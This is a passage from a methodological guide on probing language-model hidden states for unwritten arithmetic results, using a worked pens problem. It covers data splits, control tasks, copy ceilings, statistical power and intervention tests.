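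A complete report on the pens problem might state that size regression, circular probes and ten-label classifiers all failed to find the product, 378, at the question mark. It would add that the same probes read 319 there with 95% accuracy and would have detected a digit circle one fifth as strong as 319's. This would be evidence against the model storing the product in those codes, at that strength and token, in similarly worded problems. The model could still store 378 more faintly, at another token, or in another code.

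## Training data, splits and controls

If 378 appears in both the training and the test data, a probe can score well by memorising the hidden states for 378 and their label. A high score would then show only that different numbers have different hidden states, which is little evidence of how the model encodes them.

### What to hold out

If a researcher puts each number from 0 to 999 into 20 sentences and trains a linear probe on a random 80% of the 20,000 prompts, each number occurs in about 16 training prompts. Almost every test number therefore also appears in training, and a linear probe with 4,096 inputs can easily memorise 1,000 labels.

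Splitting by number, as Levy and Geva did, fixes this by keeping all 20 prompts with 378 on the same side of the split. The wording can leak too, so word problems in the test set also need templates (sentences with slots for the numbers) that weren't used in training.

| Split | What is new in the test data | What the probe can still exploit |
|---|---|---|
| By prompt | Combinations of number and sentence | Memorised hidden states for each number |
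| By number | Numbers | Quirks of the training sentences |
| By number and template | Numbers and sentences | Patterns common to the whole dataset |

For the pens problem, the training and test sets should have no products in common. Removing 58 pens instead of 59 changes the answer but not the product, 378, so a probe trained on one version could recognise the pair 27 and 14 in the other. Splitting by product puts both versions in the same set, along with 18 × 21 and 42 × 9, which also equal 378.

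The operands 27 and 14 would still occur in training with other partners. A stricter split reserves some operands for testing, but it leaves less usable data. Reserving a fifth of the operands leaves 64% of the pairs for training and 4% for testing. The other 32% contain one operand from each group and must be discarded.

When a dataset has few templates or questions, a researcher can leave out one at a time and train the probe on the rest. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) did this for a probe with 53,781 parameters that labelled timesteps as "must halt" or "safe". The training data contained only 48 distinct "must halt" questions. The probe was right for 29 of the 48 (60%) when each was left out in turn, compared with an expected 37% for a probe that had only memorised the other questions. The significance test was based on the 48 questions, not the 357 timesteps, because timesteps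 from the same question are not independent.

### How much leaks inflate a score

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) measured the effect of a leaky split. The probes estimated a slowly changing quantity while language models processed long artificial sequences. The random split was leaky because it placed test positions beside training positions that had similar values. Across 240 combinations of model and sequence type, the median R² was 0.986 with the random split and 0.976 on sequences the probe had not trained on.

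The leak usually made little difference, but there were exceptions. For one slow process in Qwen3.5-9B, R² fell from 0.88 with the random split to 0.74 on new sequences, and to 0.64 when the probe was trained on one stretch of a sequence and tested on the rest. With either of the stricter splits, scores for this type of process fell steadily as its main parameter increased, a trend that the random split hid.

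The same problem arises whenever one text supplies many hidden states. To avoid it, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, kept all hidden states from a model's reasoning about one question in the same group. *Checkpoint Reload Explains Most of the Measured State Gap* (2026) allowed related windows from one sequence on both sides of its split and acknowledges that the resulting R² of about 0.9 is optimistic.

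### Twenty-six numbers in 4,096 dimensions

Having too few distinct numbers causes a similar problem. The probe that Cacioli used to find a size direction for interventions had an R² of 1.0 at every layer. It had 4,097 parameters and only 26 numbers to fit, so it could fit them exactly in infinitely many ways.

Cacioli had planned to choose a layer by its fit, but every layer had a perfect score. Cacioli instead tested interventions at several layers and checked that the main direction of variation correlated above 0.80 with the logarithm.

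More sentences per number would not have solved the problem, because the probe would still have had only 26 numbers to memorise. Holding out each number in turn, training on the other 25 and predicting the one held out would give a more informative score. Using several hundred numbers would be better still.

Classifiers can overfit in the same way. A linear probe on 4,096 coordinates can perfectly fit any two-class labelling of 4,097 typical points, and half of all possible labellings of 8,194 such points. A perfect score on training data of this size is therefore no evidence that the model encodes the property.

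### Uneven digits

Ordinary text favours small numbers, and it also contains far more numbers that begin with 1 than with 9. In Cacioli's count of whole numbers in web documents, the leading digits were within one or two percentage points of Benford's law, which gives the leading digit d a probability of

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

If numbers follow Benford's law, a probe that always outputs 1 would get about 30% of leading digits right. Under the same law, 0 is the most common second digit (12.0%) and the most common third digit (10.2%). Real text contains many round numbers, so zeros are probably more common than that. It is safer to count the digits in the test data and compute a separate baseline for each position.

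Sampling the digits evenly is better still. In natural text, a researcher can replace the original numbers with evenly sampled ones, although this will produce some odd sentences, such as a recipe with 378 eggs.

Sampling operands evenly doesn't give evenly distributed products. For example, the last digits of the products are unevenly distributed even when the last digits of both factors are evenly distributed.

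| Last digit of the product | Share of problems |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27% |
| 2, 4, 6 or 8 | 12% each |
| 5 | 9% |
| 1, 3, 7 or 9 | 4% each |

A probe that always outputs 0 would get the last digit right 27% of the time, and one that always outputs "even" would get the parity right 75% of the time. To balance the digits, the researcher can keep all the products ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 and discard some of the others, which leaves 40% of the problems. The researcher can also keep all the problems and average the accuracies for the ten digits, so that a constant output scores 10%.

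### Operands that give away the product

In a problem of the form a × b − c, the product should differ from every number in the question and from the answer. Otherwise, a probe for the product could succeed by reading an input or the answer. This requirement rules out multiplying by 1, subtracting 0 and subtracting the whole product.

Different numbers can share digits. In the pens problem, 378 and 319 both begin with 3, so a probe that reads the answer's hundreds digit would also be right about the product's. If c is a random two-digit number and the last two digits of the product are evenly distributed, the hundreds digits match in about 45% of problems. Removing 95 pens instead of 59 would give 283, which differs from 378 in every position. Testing on problems where every digit differs separates the product from the answer, but the probe might still compute the product from copies of the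 inputs. Checking for that requires a different baseline, the copy ceiling.

### Natural and synthetic text

Though templates make it easy to control the numbers, Štefánik and colleagues recommend training probes meant for practical use on natural text, because their probes transferred from natural text to bare arithmetic but not in the other direction.

The result comes from one small model, and the two kinds of training data are more alike than they sound. The natural texts came from eight datasets with about 700,000 passages in total, about 84% of them from three datasets of mathematical or numerical questions. If the training data had a similar mix, the probes may have transferred to arithmetic partly because they were trained on related text.

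Probe size may also have contributed. The researchers normally used 100 dimensions, but they used 500 for the probes they trained and tested on natural text. Training a 500-dimensional probe on synthetic data would show whether this mattered.

For the pens problem, a sensible approach is to train the probe on word problems with many different wordings, then test it on new wordings and on bare expressions such as 27 × 14 − 59. Reporting the two scores separately would show whether the probe depends on the wording.

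### Control tasks and random labels

A control task measures how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang introduced the idea in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) for probes that identify parts of speech. They gave each word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them, because they have nothing to do with grammar. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. The table shows results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

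| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real tags, but it was much better at memorising random ones. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe was slightly less accurate (96.6%) but had higher selectivity (31.4).

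As a control task for number probes, a researcher can assign each number a random digit and use that digit as its label in every prompt. Accuracy on this task depends on whether the test numbers also appear in the probe's training data. Hewitt and Liang point out that no probe can learn the random label of a word missing from that data. If the test numbers are all new, control accuracy must be near 10%, and selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus chance.

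When no test number appears in the training data, selectivity adds no evidence beyond the probe's accuracy, although Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the property. The control task still measures how well the probe can memorise numbers if the data is split by prompt. With a split by number, a control score clearly above 10% reveals a leak between the training and test data. This can happen, for example, if the researcher treats 78 and 078 as different numbers when splitting the data but gives them the same label.

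*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because the best model for one just memorises the tags of known words and guesses the most common tag for new ones. This is a fair objection to using control tasks as a general measure of a probe's quality, but not to using them as a test of memorisation.

### Random vectors and random networks

Kadlčík and colleagues used random and shuffled vectors as controls. A good score on either would point to an error in the experiment. Their whole-number probes scored zero on both, but a probe for one decimal digit should score about 10% by chance.

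Neither control shows what the model's layers contribute. To measure this, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing a trained model with copies whose weights are random. In one experiment, probes on BERT, an early language model, predicted whether a film review was positive far better than guessing at every layer. But at every layer, a statistical test failed to distinguish their accuracy from that of probes on 100 random networks. Random layers still pass on information about the words, which is often enough to judge a review.

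One experiment on the locations of places used a control model that kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers. This control suits number probes because the vector for 378 already contains much of what a probe might read. The difference between the probe scores on the trained model and the control estimates what the trained layers add.

The paper also suggests randomly rotating the hidden states as a low-compute control. This wouldn't work for a ridge probe if every hidden state got the same rotation, because the probe's fitted weights would rotate in the same way and its predictions would be identical.

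### Searching many layers and positions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which a standard brain-scan analysis found apparent responses to photographs in a dead salmon. The researchers tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. The paper produced the same kind of error by searching the layers and main directions of a BERT with random weights for correlations with the tone of film reviews.

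A researcher who probes 32 layers at five token positions trains 160 probes. Even if none of them can decode the number, a 5% significance test would give about eight false positives on average. The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/160, or about 0.0003. It is stricter than necessary here because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states.

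A permutation test takes this similarity into account. The researcher shuffles the labels among the numbers, retrains all 160 probes and records the best score, then repeats this B times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles whose best score is at least the real best score) / (B + 1)

A permutation test with 99 shuffles of the labels can't give a p-value below 0.01. All prompts that contain the same number, such as 378, must get the same shuffled label, because a probe tends to be right or wrong about all of them together. Shuffling each prompt separately would give too many false positives.

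Another solution is to use three separate sets of numbers, one to train the probe, one to choose the layer and position, and one to measure the reported accuracy.

### How many test numbers

The test set must be large enough to distinguish a weak signal from chance. Suppose a digit probe's true accuracy is 15%, chance is 10%, and the researcher wants an 80% probability of detecting the difference with a one-sided 5% test. The number of test items needed is approximately

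n = [(1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is 0.10 and p₁ is 0.15. The two terms in the numerator are 0.494 and 0.301. Their sum divided by 0.05 is 15.9, and squaring that gives an n of about 250. With that many items, the probe needs an accuracy of just over 13% to pass the test.

| True accuracy | Items for one probe | Items for 160 probes with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
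| 12% | 1,470 | 4,220 |
| 15% | 250 | 700 |
| 20% | 70 | 190 |

The correction is necessary even for effects of this size, because with 250 items and no signal, the best of 160 independent probes would typically score about 15%. A higher baseline also increases the number of items needed. Distinguishing 32% accuracy from the 27% baseline for the last digit of a product takes about 500 items.

The formula assumes independent items. If each number appears in m prompts and the correlation between the results for the same number is ρ, the effective sample size is

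n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 50 numbers in five prompts each and a correlation of 0.5, 250 prompts are worth only about 83 independent ones.

Comparing two probes requires a different test. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses McNemar's test, which counts only the items that exactly one probe gets right. Suppose a circular probe is right on 30 numbers that a regression probe gets wrong, and the reverse is true for 12. The test statistic is (30 − 12)²/(30 + 12), or 7.7, which is above the 5% threshold of 3.84.

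They also estimate that a probe with 4,096 inputs needs about 40,000 training examples to come within five percentage points of the best possible accuracy. The estimate seems to rest on a mistake in counting the possible probes. They multiply the number of weights by 2³², the number of values each weight can take, but they should have raised 2³² to the power of the number of weights, since the weights vary independently. The corrected formula gives about 73 million examples, far too many to be a practical guide. The sizes they recommend did give at least 80% power in their experiments, but plotting accuracy against the amount of training data is a better way to choose a size.

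## Reading intermediate results that are never written

The choice of code also affects how easily a probe can find 378 in a model that never multiplied 27 by 14. If the model holds copies of the logarithms of 27 and 14, a size probe can add them to get the logarithm of 378. If the copies are on an evenly spaced scale instead, the probe could add them to get the sum, 41. A researcher therefore needs to know what a probe could achieve from copies of the inputs alone.

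### What a linear probe can build from copies

Suppose a hidden state contains a copy of a and a copy of b, each in some code, and nothing that depends on both. Every output of a linear probe then has the form

output = f(a) + g(b)

where f and g depend on the codes and on the probe's weights. The probe can reproduce any quantity that splits into one part for each input, such as a sum or the logarithm of a product.

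It can also come misleadingly close to quantities that don't split. Take two factors that each range from 12 to 31, with copies on an evenly spaced scale. The best linear estimate of the product is

21.5a + 21.5b − 462.25

For 27 and 14, this gives 419 instead of the correct product, 378. Across all 400 pairs, though, its R² is 0.965, even though neither the model nor the probe multiplies the numbers.

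The last digit of a sum is much safer. Its position on a circle depends on products of features of a and features of b, which a linear probe can't form from separate copies. A neural-network probe can. For each pair of last digits, such as 7 and 4, it could use one hidden unit that computes

max(0, [a ends in 7] + [b ends in 4] − 1)

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The unit outputs 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. With 100 such units, the probe could store the last digit of every sum or product as a lookup table.

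### The copy ceiling

Merin turns this into a baseline called the copy ceiling. To compute it, the researcher gives the probe one-hot codes of the inputs in place of hidden states. A one-hot code for a digit is a list of ten numbers, with a 1 in that digit's place and zeros elsewhere. Any function of a single digit is linear in its one-hot code, so a linear probe can do no better on hidden states that hold only copies of the inputs than it does on these codes. Accuracy above this ceiling is the evidence for a computed value.

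The ceilings for last digits are simple enough to work out by hand. The values in the table hold for a logistic regression and inputs whose last digits are equally common.

| Value to read | Always guessing the most common label | Copy ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a sum is odd or even | 50% | 50% |
| Last digit of a sum | 10% | 10% |
| Whether a product is odd or even | 75% | 100% |
| Last digit of a product | 27% | 52% |

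Knowing the last digit of one input to a sum leaves all ten possible last digits of the result equally likely. Logistic regression minimises its loss by giving each label a probability of 10%, so it does no better than chance.

Products reveal more. A product is odd only if both factors are odd, and a linear probe can learn that rule by counting the odd factors. It can also learn that the product is a multiple of 5 if either factor ends in 0 or 5, which happens in 36% of pairs. In those pairs, knowing whether the product is odd or even fixes the last digit. In the other 64%, four last digits remain equally likely. The ceiling is therefore

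0.36 + 0.64 × 1/4 = 0.52

For 27 × 14, copies of the two factors are enough to narrow the product's last digit to 2, 4, 6 or 8. A probe with 50% accuracy, averaged over all pairs of last digits, would seem far better than chance. But a probe could reach a higher accuracy from the copies alone, so this result would provide no evidence that the model had multiplied the numbers.

The highest accuracy a probe can reach from the inputs alone depends on how the researcher trains it. A linear rule that calls a sum odd unless both inputs are even is right 75% of the time, although logistic regression on balanced data would not find it. The researcher therefore has to measure this ceiling with the same kind of probe, trained and tested on the same problems. For a neural network with enough hidden units and training data, the ceiling could be 100%.

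### Operands at layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B

Sun and colleagues probed the first digit of three-digit sums. A linear classifier can add the sizes of the two inputs and divide the result into hundreds, so it could in principle score perfectly using copies of the inputs alone. A computed sum could not improve on that score, so they needed a different control.

Sun and colleagues found that probes on late layers could read the correct first digit with over 90% accuracy, in a dataset that deliberately included additions Gemma got wrong. There was good reason to suspect that the probes did the addition themselves, which would produce the same result because the inputs determine the correct sum whatever the model answers.

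The operand control makes this unlikely, because neural-network probes could read the inputs' digits at layer 5 but could read the sum only in much deeper layers.

However, the control has a gap because learning to add from 560 training examples is harder than learning to read one digit, and later layers might hold the inputs in a form that is easier to add. Probing for the input digits again in the late layers would help. If they had become hard to read by the time the sum appeared, copies of the digits could not explain the result.

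### Sub-answers before the written working

In *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) also studied when a model computes a value it does not write. They used problems such as finding a when a = 1 + b and b = 3 + 2. The model needs the value of b, 5, to get the final answer, 6. They trained a probe at each token position and layer, and used 90% accuracy as the threshold for saying the model had derived a value.

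When models wrote out their working, the probes applied before the writing began read b correctly in 50.5% of problems and a in 17.9%. Probes applied within the written working were 95% to 100% accurate. The published version, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2026), concludes that models work out sub-answers while they write, and that the written steps therefore faithfully reflect the computation.

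Merin repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. In the version where the model answers immediately, the probe read b with up to 58% accuracy at the last prompt token, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common value. This result is hard to interpret because it is far above the baseline but misses the 90% threshold.

The 90% threshold is also doubtful. In the version with written working, the same kind of probe read the first operand of b's equation (the 3 in 3 + 2) with only 59% accuracy at the last prompt token. Under the 90% rule, this input would count as absent, but Merin's matched prompts showed that it was present.

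### Combined inputs and the right operation

Merin's first stricter test compared probe accuracy with the copy ceiling, the highest accuracy that copies alone would allow. At every position tested, probes read the remainder of b after division by 5 with accuracy 12 to 38 percentage points above this ceiling. The hidden states therefore contained something that depended on both inputs of b's equation.

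If a model has a separate pattern for each pair of inputs, a probe can read every function of the pair, so reading their sum doesn't show that the model computed it. Just before Qwen wrote b in its working, Merin's probes could read four arbitrary functions of the two digits with 99% to 100% accuracy, so accuracy couldn't distinguish the result Qwen needed from any other combination of the digits.

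Merin's solution is an operation swap, which compares problems that require a + b with otherwise identical ones that require a − b (here a and b are just two inputs). After removing the copies, the test measures how much of the remaining variation in the hidden states each result explains. It then computes

D₊ = share of a + b − share of a − b, on plus problems

D₋ = share of a − b − share of a + b, on minus problems

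I = (D₊ + D₋) / 2

A general preference for sums or for differences cancels out in I. Passing requires D₊ and D₋ to be positive and I to be both reliably above zero and at least 0.30 times N, the average share explained by the result the problem needs. Merin set this standard using 420 artificial datasets that contained mixtures of the inputs but did not specifically encode the result.

The unwritten sum in Ouro-1.4B passed, although the signal was tiny.

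| | Share of a + b | Share of a − b |
|---|---|---|
| Plus problems | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Minus problems | 0.001 | 0.008 |

D₊ is 0.002 and D₋ is 0.007, which gives I = 0.0045. N is 0.007, so I/N is about 0.64 from these rounded figures (Merin reports 0.63). The swap shows that the hidden state reflects the operation the problem needs, but the signal could still be the finished answer with the last number added back.

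On the problems from Kudo and colleagues, the operation swap gave no clear result at any position. The hidden states favoured the difference on both plus and minus problems. Merin saw the same pattern a few tokens before the model wrote b in its working, so this pattern doesn't show that the sub-answer was absent.

### Interventions can also pick up copies

A researcher can test whether a model has already computed b by replacing the part of the hidden state that seems to carry b with the same part from another problem. The result can mislead, because that part may also carry a copied input digit. When Merin made the replacement at the end of b's equation, Qwen wrote the other problem's b in 30% of cases. After Merin removed the directions that carried the copied digit, the figure fell to 2%. Replacing only those directions changed the written b in 96% of cases.

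The corrected test can detect values that the model uses. Applied one token before Qwen wrote b, the test changed the written value in 61% of cases. It also worked when the model went from a city to a capital without writing the country. Applied at the city's token, it changed the answer in 79% of cases. However, removing the copies may also remove much of the computed value. In small transformers that Merin trained to use an unwritten value, the test missed that value in some models when only about a third of the value's directions remained.

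For direct answers, Merin therefore also replaced whole hidden states, which avoids having to find the right directions. The main test used pairs of problems with the same answer:

| | b | a |
|---|---|---|
| First problem | 3 + 2 = 5 | 1 + b = 6 |
| Second problem | 3 + 1 = 4 | 2 + b = 6 |

If the model carried b forward separately, copying the second problem's hidden states into the first should give 1 + 4 = 5, which is not the answer to either problem. Merin replaced the states in every layer at all five positions between b's equation and the token just before the answer. The model gave the predicted answer in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. When Merin instead replaced the states at the operand that differed, the model gave that answer in 88% to 90% of pairs.

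This supports Kudo and colleagues' conclusion for the sub-answer on its own. Qwen didn't carry b past its equation in these problems. It took the inputs from their own tokens, which affected the answer through layer 23 of 28.

The test could not detect a finished answer that the model carried forward, because both problems had the same answer. In pairs with different answers, the replacement produced the second problem's answer in about 8% of cases, mostly because of the equals sign just before the answer. A weak early answer therefore remains possible. For problems with written working, Merin's tests couldn't establish whether the model held b before it started to write.

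The probe's 58% accuracy would have been a poor guide to any of this, because it was measured at the question mark, where replacing the whole hidden state didn't change the answer. The study covers one model and single-digit problems, which have few enough combinations to memorise, so it doesn't show how models handle problems like 27 × 14 − 59.

### Models trained to reason without words

Some models have extra steps to compute before they answer. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied one such method, CODI. It trains a model to produce a fixed number of vectors, called latent tokens, between the question and the answer instead of writing out its working.

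They trained a three-layer transformer on calculations of the form

new state = (old state × next input + 1) mod 50

If the first two inputs are 27 and 14, the first intermediate state is 379 mod 50, which is 29. Combining this state with a third input gives the answer. Because there are only 50 possible states, a classifier can have a separate label for each, and the researcher doesn't have to guess whether the model represents the states as digits, circles or a number line.

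Linear probes read the intermediate state from the marker before the latent tokens and from all six latent tokens, with confidence close to 1. Copies can't explain this confidence, because they leave even the last digit of most products uncertain. The logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to earlier hidden states, gave the correct state an average probability of only 0.36 to 0.71 in the latent tokens.

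The model depended more on some positions where the state was readable than on others. Liang and Pan changed the second input, which made the answer wrong, then restored the original hidden state at one position. Restoring it at the marker after the second layer recovered every answer. Recovery was about 80% at the first latent token, about 70% at the second, and zero at later ones. These replacements moved whole hidden states, so they could have carried copies of the inputs along with the intermediate result.

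In calculations with four or more steps, probes and the logit lens reliably found only the last one or two intermediate states before the answer. Liang and Pan attribute this to the arithmetic. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 leaves only five possible results, so most information about earlier states no longer affects the answer. With a prime modulus such as 41, multiplying different states by the same nonzero input always gives different results. The model then performed much worse, and even the last intermediate state was unreadable.

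So if a probe finds no early state in such a model, there may be none to find. This matters less for the pens problem, because subtracting 59 doesn't erase information about the product.

### Problems for the full test of 378

A full test of the pens problem needs a model that can solve it without writing out the steps. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of a set of school word problems with written steps but only 8.7% without. Qwen2.5 7B dropped from 89.2% to 19.8%. Many of those problems are longer than the pens problem, but a researcher should still measure accuracy without written steps first and analyse correct answers separately.

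Llama 3.1 8B is convenient if it passes this check, because it writes 319 as one token, so it must have computed the whole answer by the last prompt token. The factors can run from 12 to 31, excluding those ending in 0 or 5. This gives 16 numbers and 256 ordered pairs, including 27 and 14, and every product has three digits. Combining these pairs with every number of removed pens from 10 to 99 gives 23,040 problems, which the researcher can spread over many wordings.

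Leaving out factors that end in 0 or 5 lowers the copy ceiling for the product's last digit from 52% to 25%. The ceiling stays at 25% when the copies also include the last digits of the removed number and of the answer. The researcher needs to recalculate the ceiling after any filtering, because keeping only correct answers could make some digits more common.

All problems with the same product should be in either the training set or the test set, and the test wordings should also be new. The 256 pairs have only 126 distinct products. Five-fold cross-validation uses each fifth of the products once as the test set, so every product contributes to the result. If each product counts as one independent item, 126 products are just enough to distinguish a true accuracy of 35% from the 25% ceiling with one probe, so the researcher should choose the layer and position using only the training products.

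### Positions and labels

The probe reads every layer at the 14, the word "each" after it, the 59 and the last prompt token. Only the first two positions rule out the possibility that the probe works backwards from the answer, but the model may not multiply until after them.

| Label for 378 | Probe | What copies of 27 and 14 allow |
|---|---|---|
| Base-2 logarithm: 8.562 | Ridge regression | An exact reading |
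| Hundreds digit: 3 | Ten-label classifier | Up to 100% |
| Tens digit: 7 | Ten-label classifier | Calculate from one-hot codes |
| Units digit: 8 | Ten-label classifier | 25% |
| Residue mod 100: 78 | Hundred-label classifier | Calculate from one-hot codes |
| Whole number: 378 | Sinusoidal probe | Calculate from one-hot codes |

Circular probes for the three digits would show whether the digits lie on circles. The units digit is the best test of multiplication because its ceiling is low and exact. Size and the hundreds digit are still worth probing, but success on them alone would not be evidence that the model multiplied.

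### Controls and interventions

Two positive controls use the same factors. The first removes the second step, leaving only the question of how many pens the boxes hold. The product is then the answer, so a model that answers correctly must represent it at the last prompt token, and the probe's miss rate is how often it fails to read the product there. In the second control, the question includes the total, 378, before any pens are removed. Probing the written total and the tokens after it shows whether the probes can read the number in a context that resembles the real problem. Adding artificial signals of increasing strength would then show how weak a signal of the product the probes could detect.

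For the operation swap, a matching problem could describe 27 red pens and 14 blue pens in a drawer. Both versions should remove between 10 and 19 pens so that no answer is negative. If the hidden states contain the result the model needs, the units digit of 27 × 14 should be easier to read in the box problems, and the units digit of 27 + 14 in the drawer problems. If they contain a general mixture of the inputs instead, both digits could be readable in both versions.

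To test whether the model uses the product, the researcher can pair the original problem with 28 × 14 − 73, which also equals 319. Moving the component for 392 into the original problem should change the answer to 392 − 59 = 333. The researcher first has to remove the directions that carry copies of the inputs, because the model could also calculate 333 from a copy of 28. Random directions serve as a negative control.

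| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Size is readable, but the units digit is at the copy ceiling | The probe may be adding copies, so there is no evidence of multiplication |
| The units digit is above the ceiling, but the operation swap is unclear | The model has combined the inputs, though not necessarily by multiplying |
| The units digit is above the ceiling at "each" and passes the swap | The model represents the product before it reads 59 |
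| The units digit passes both tests only at the last prompt token | The hidden state contains the product or an equivalent, such as the answer with 59 added back |
| The intervention gives 333 after removal of the input copies | The model uses the product at that position |
| All the probes are at their ceilings and the controls pass | The tested codes don't contain a detectable product at these positions |
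| All the probes are at their ceilings and the controls fail | The test can't tell whether the product is present |
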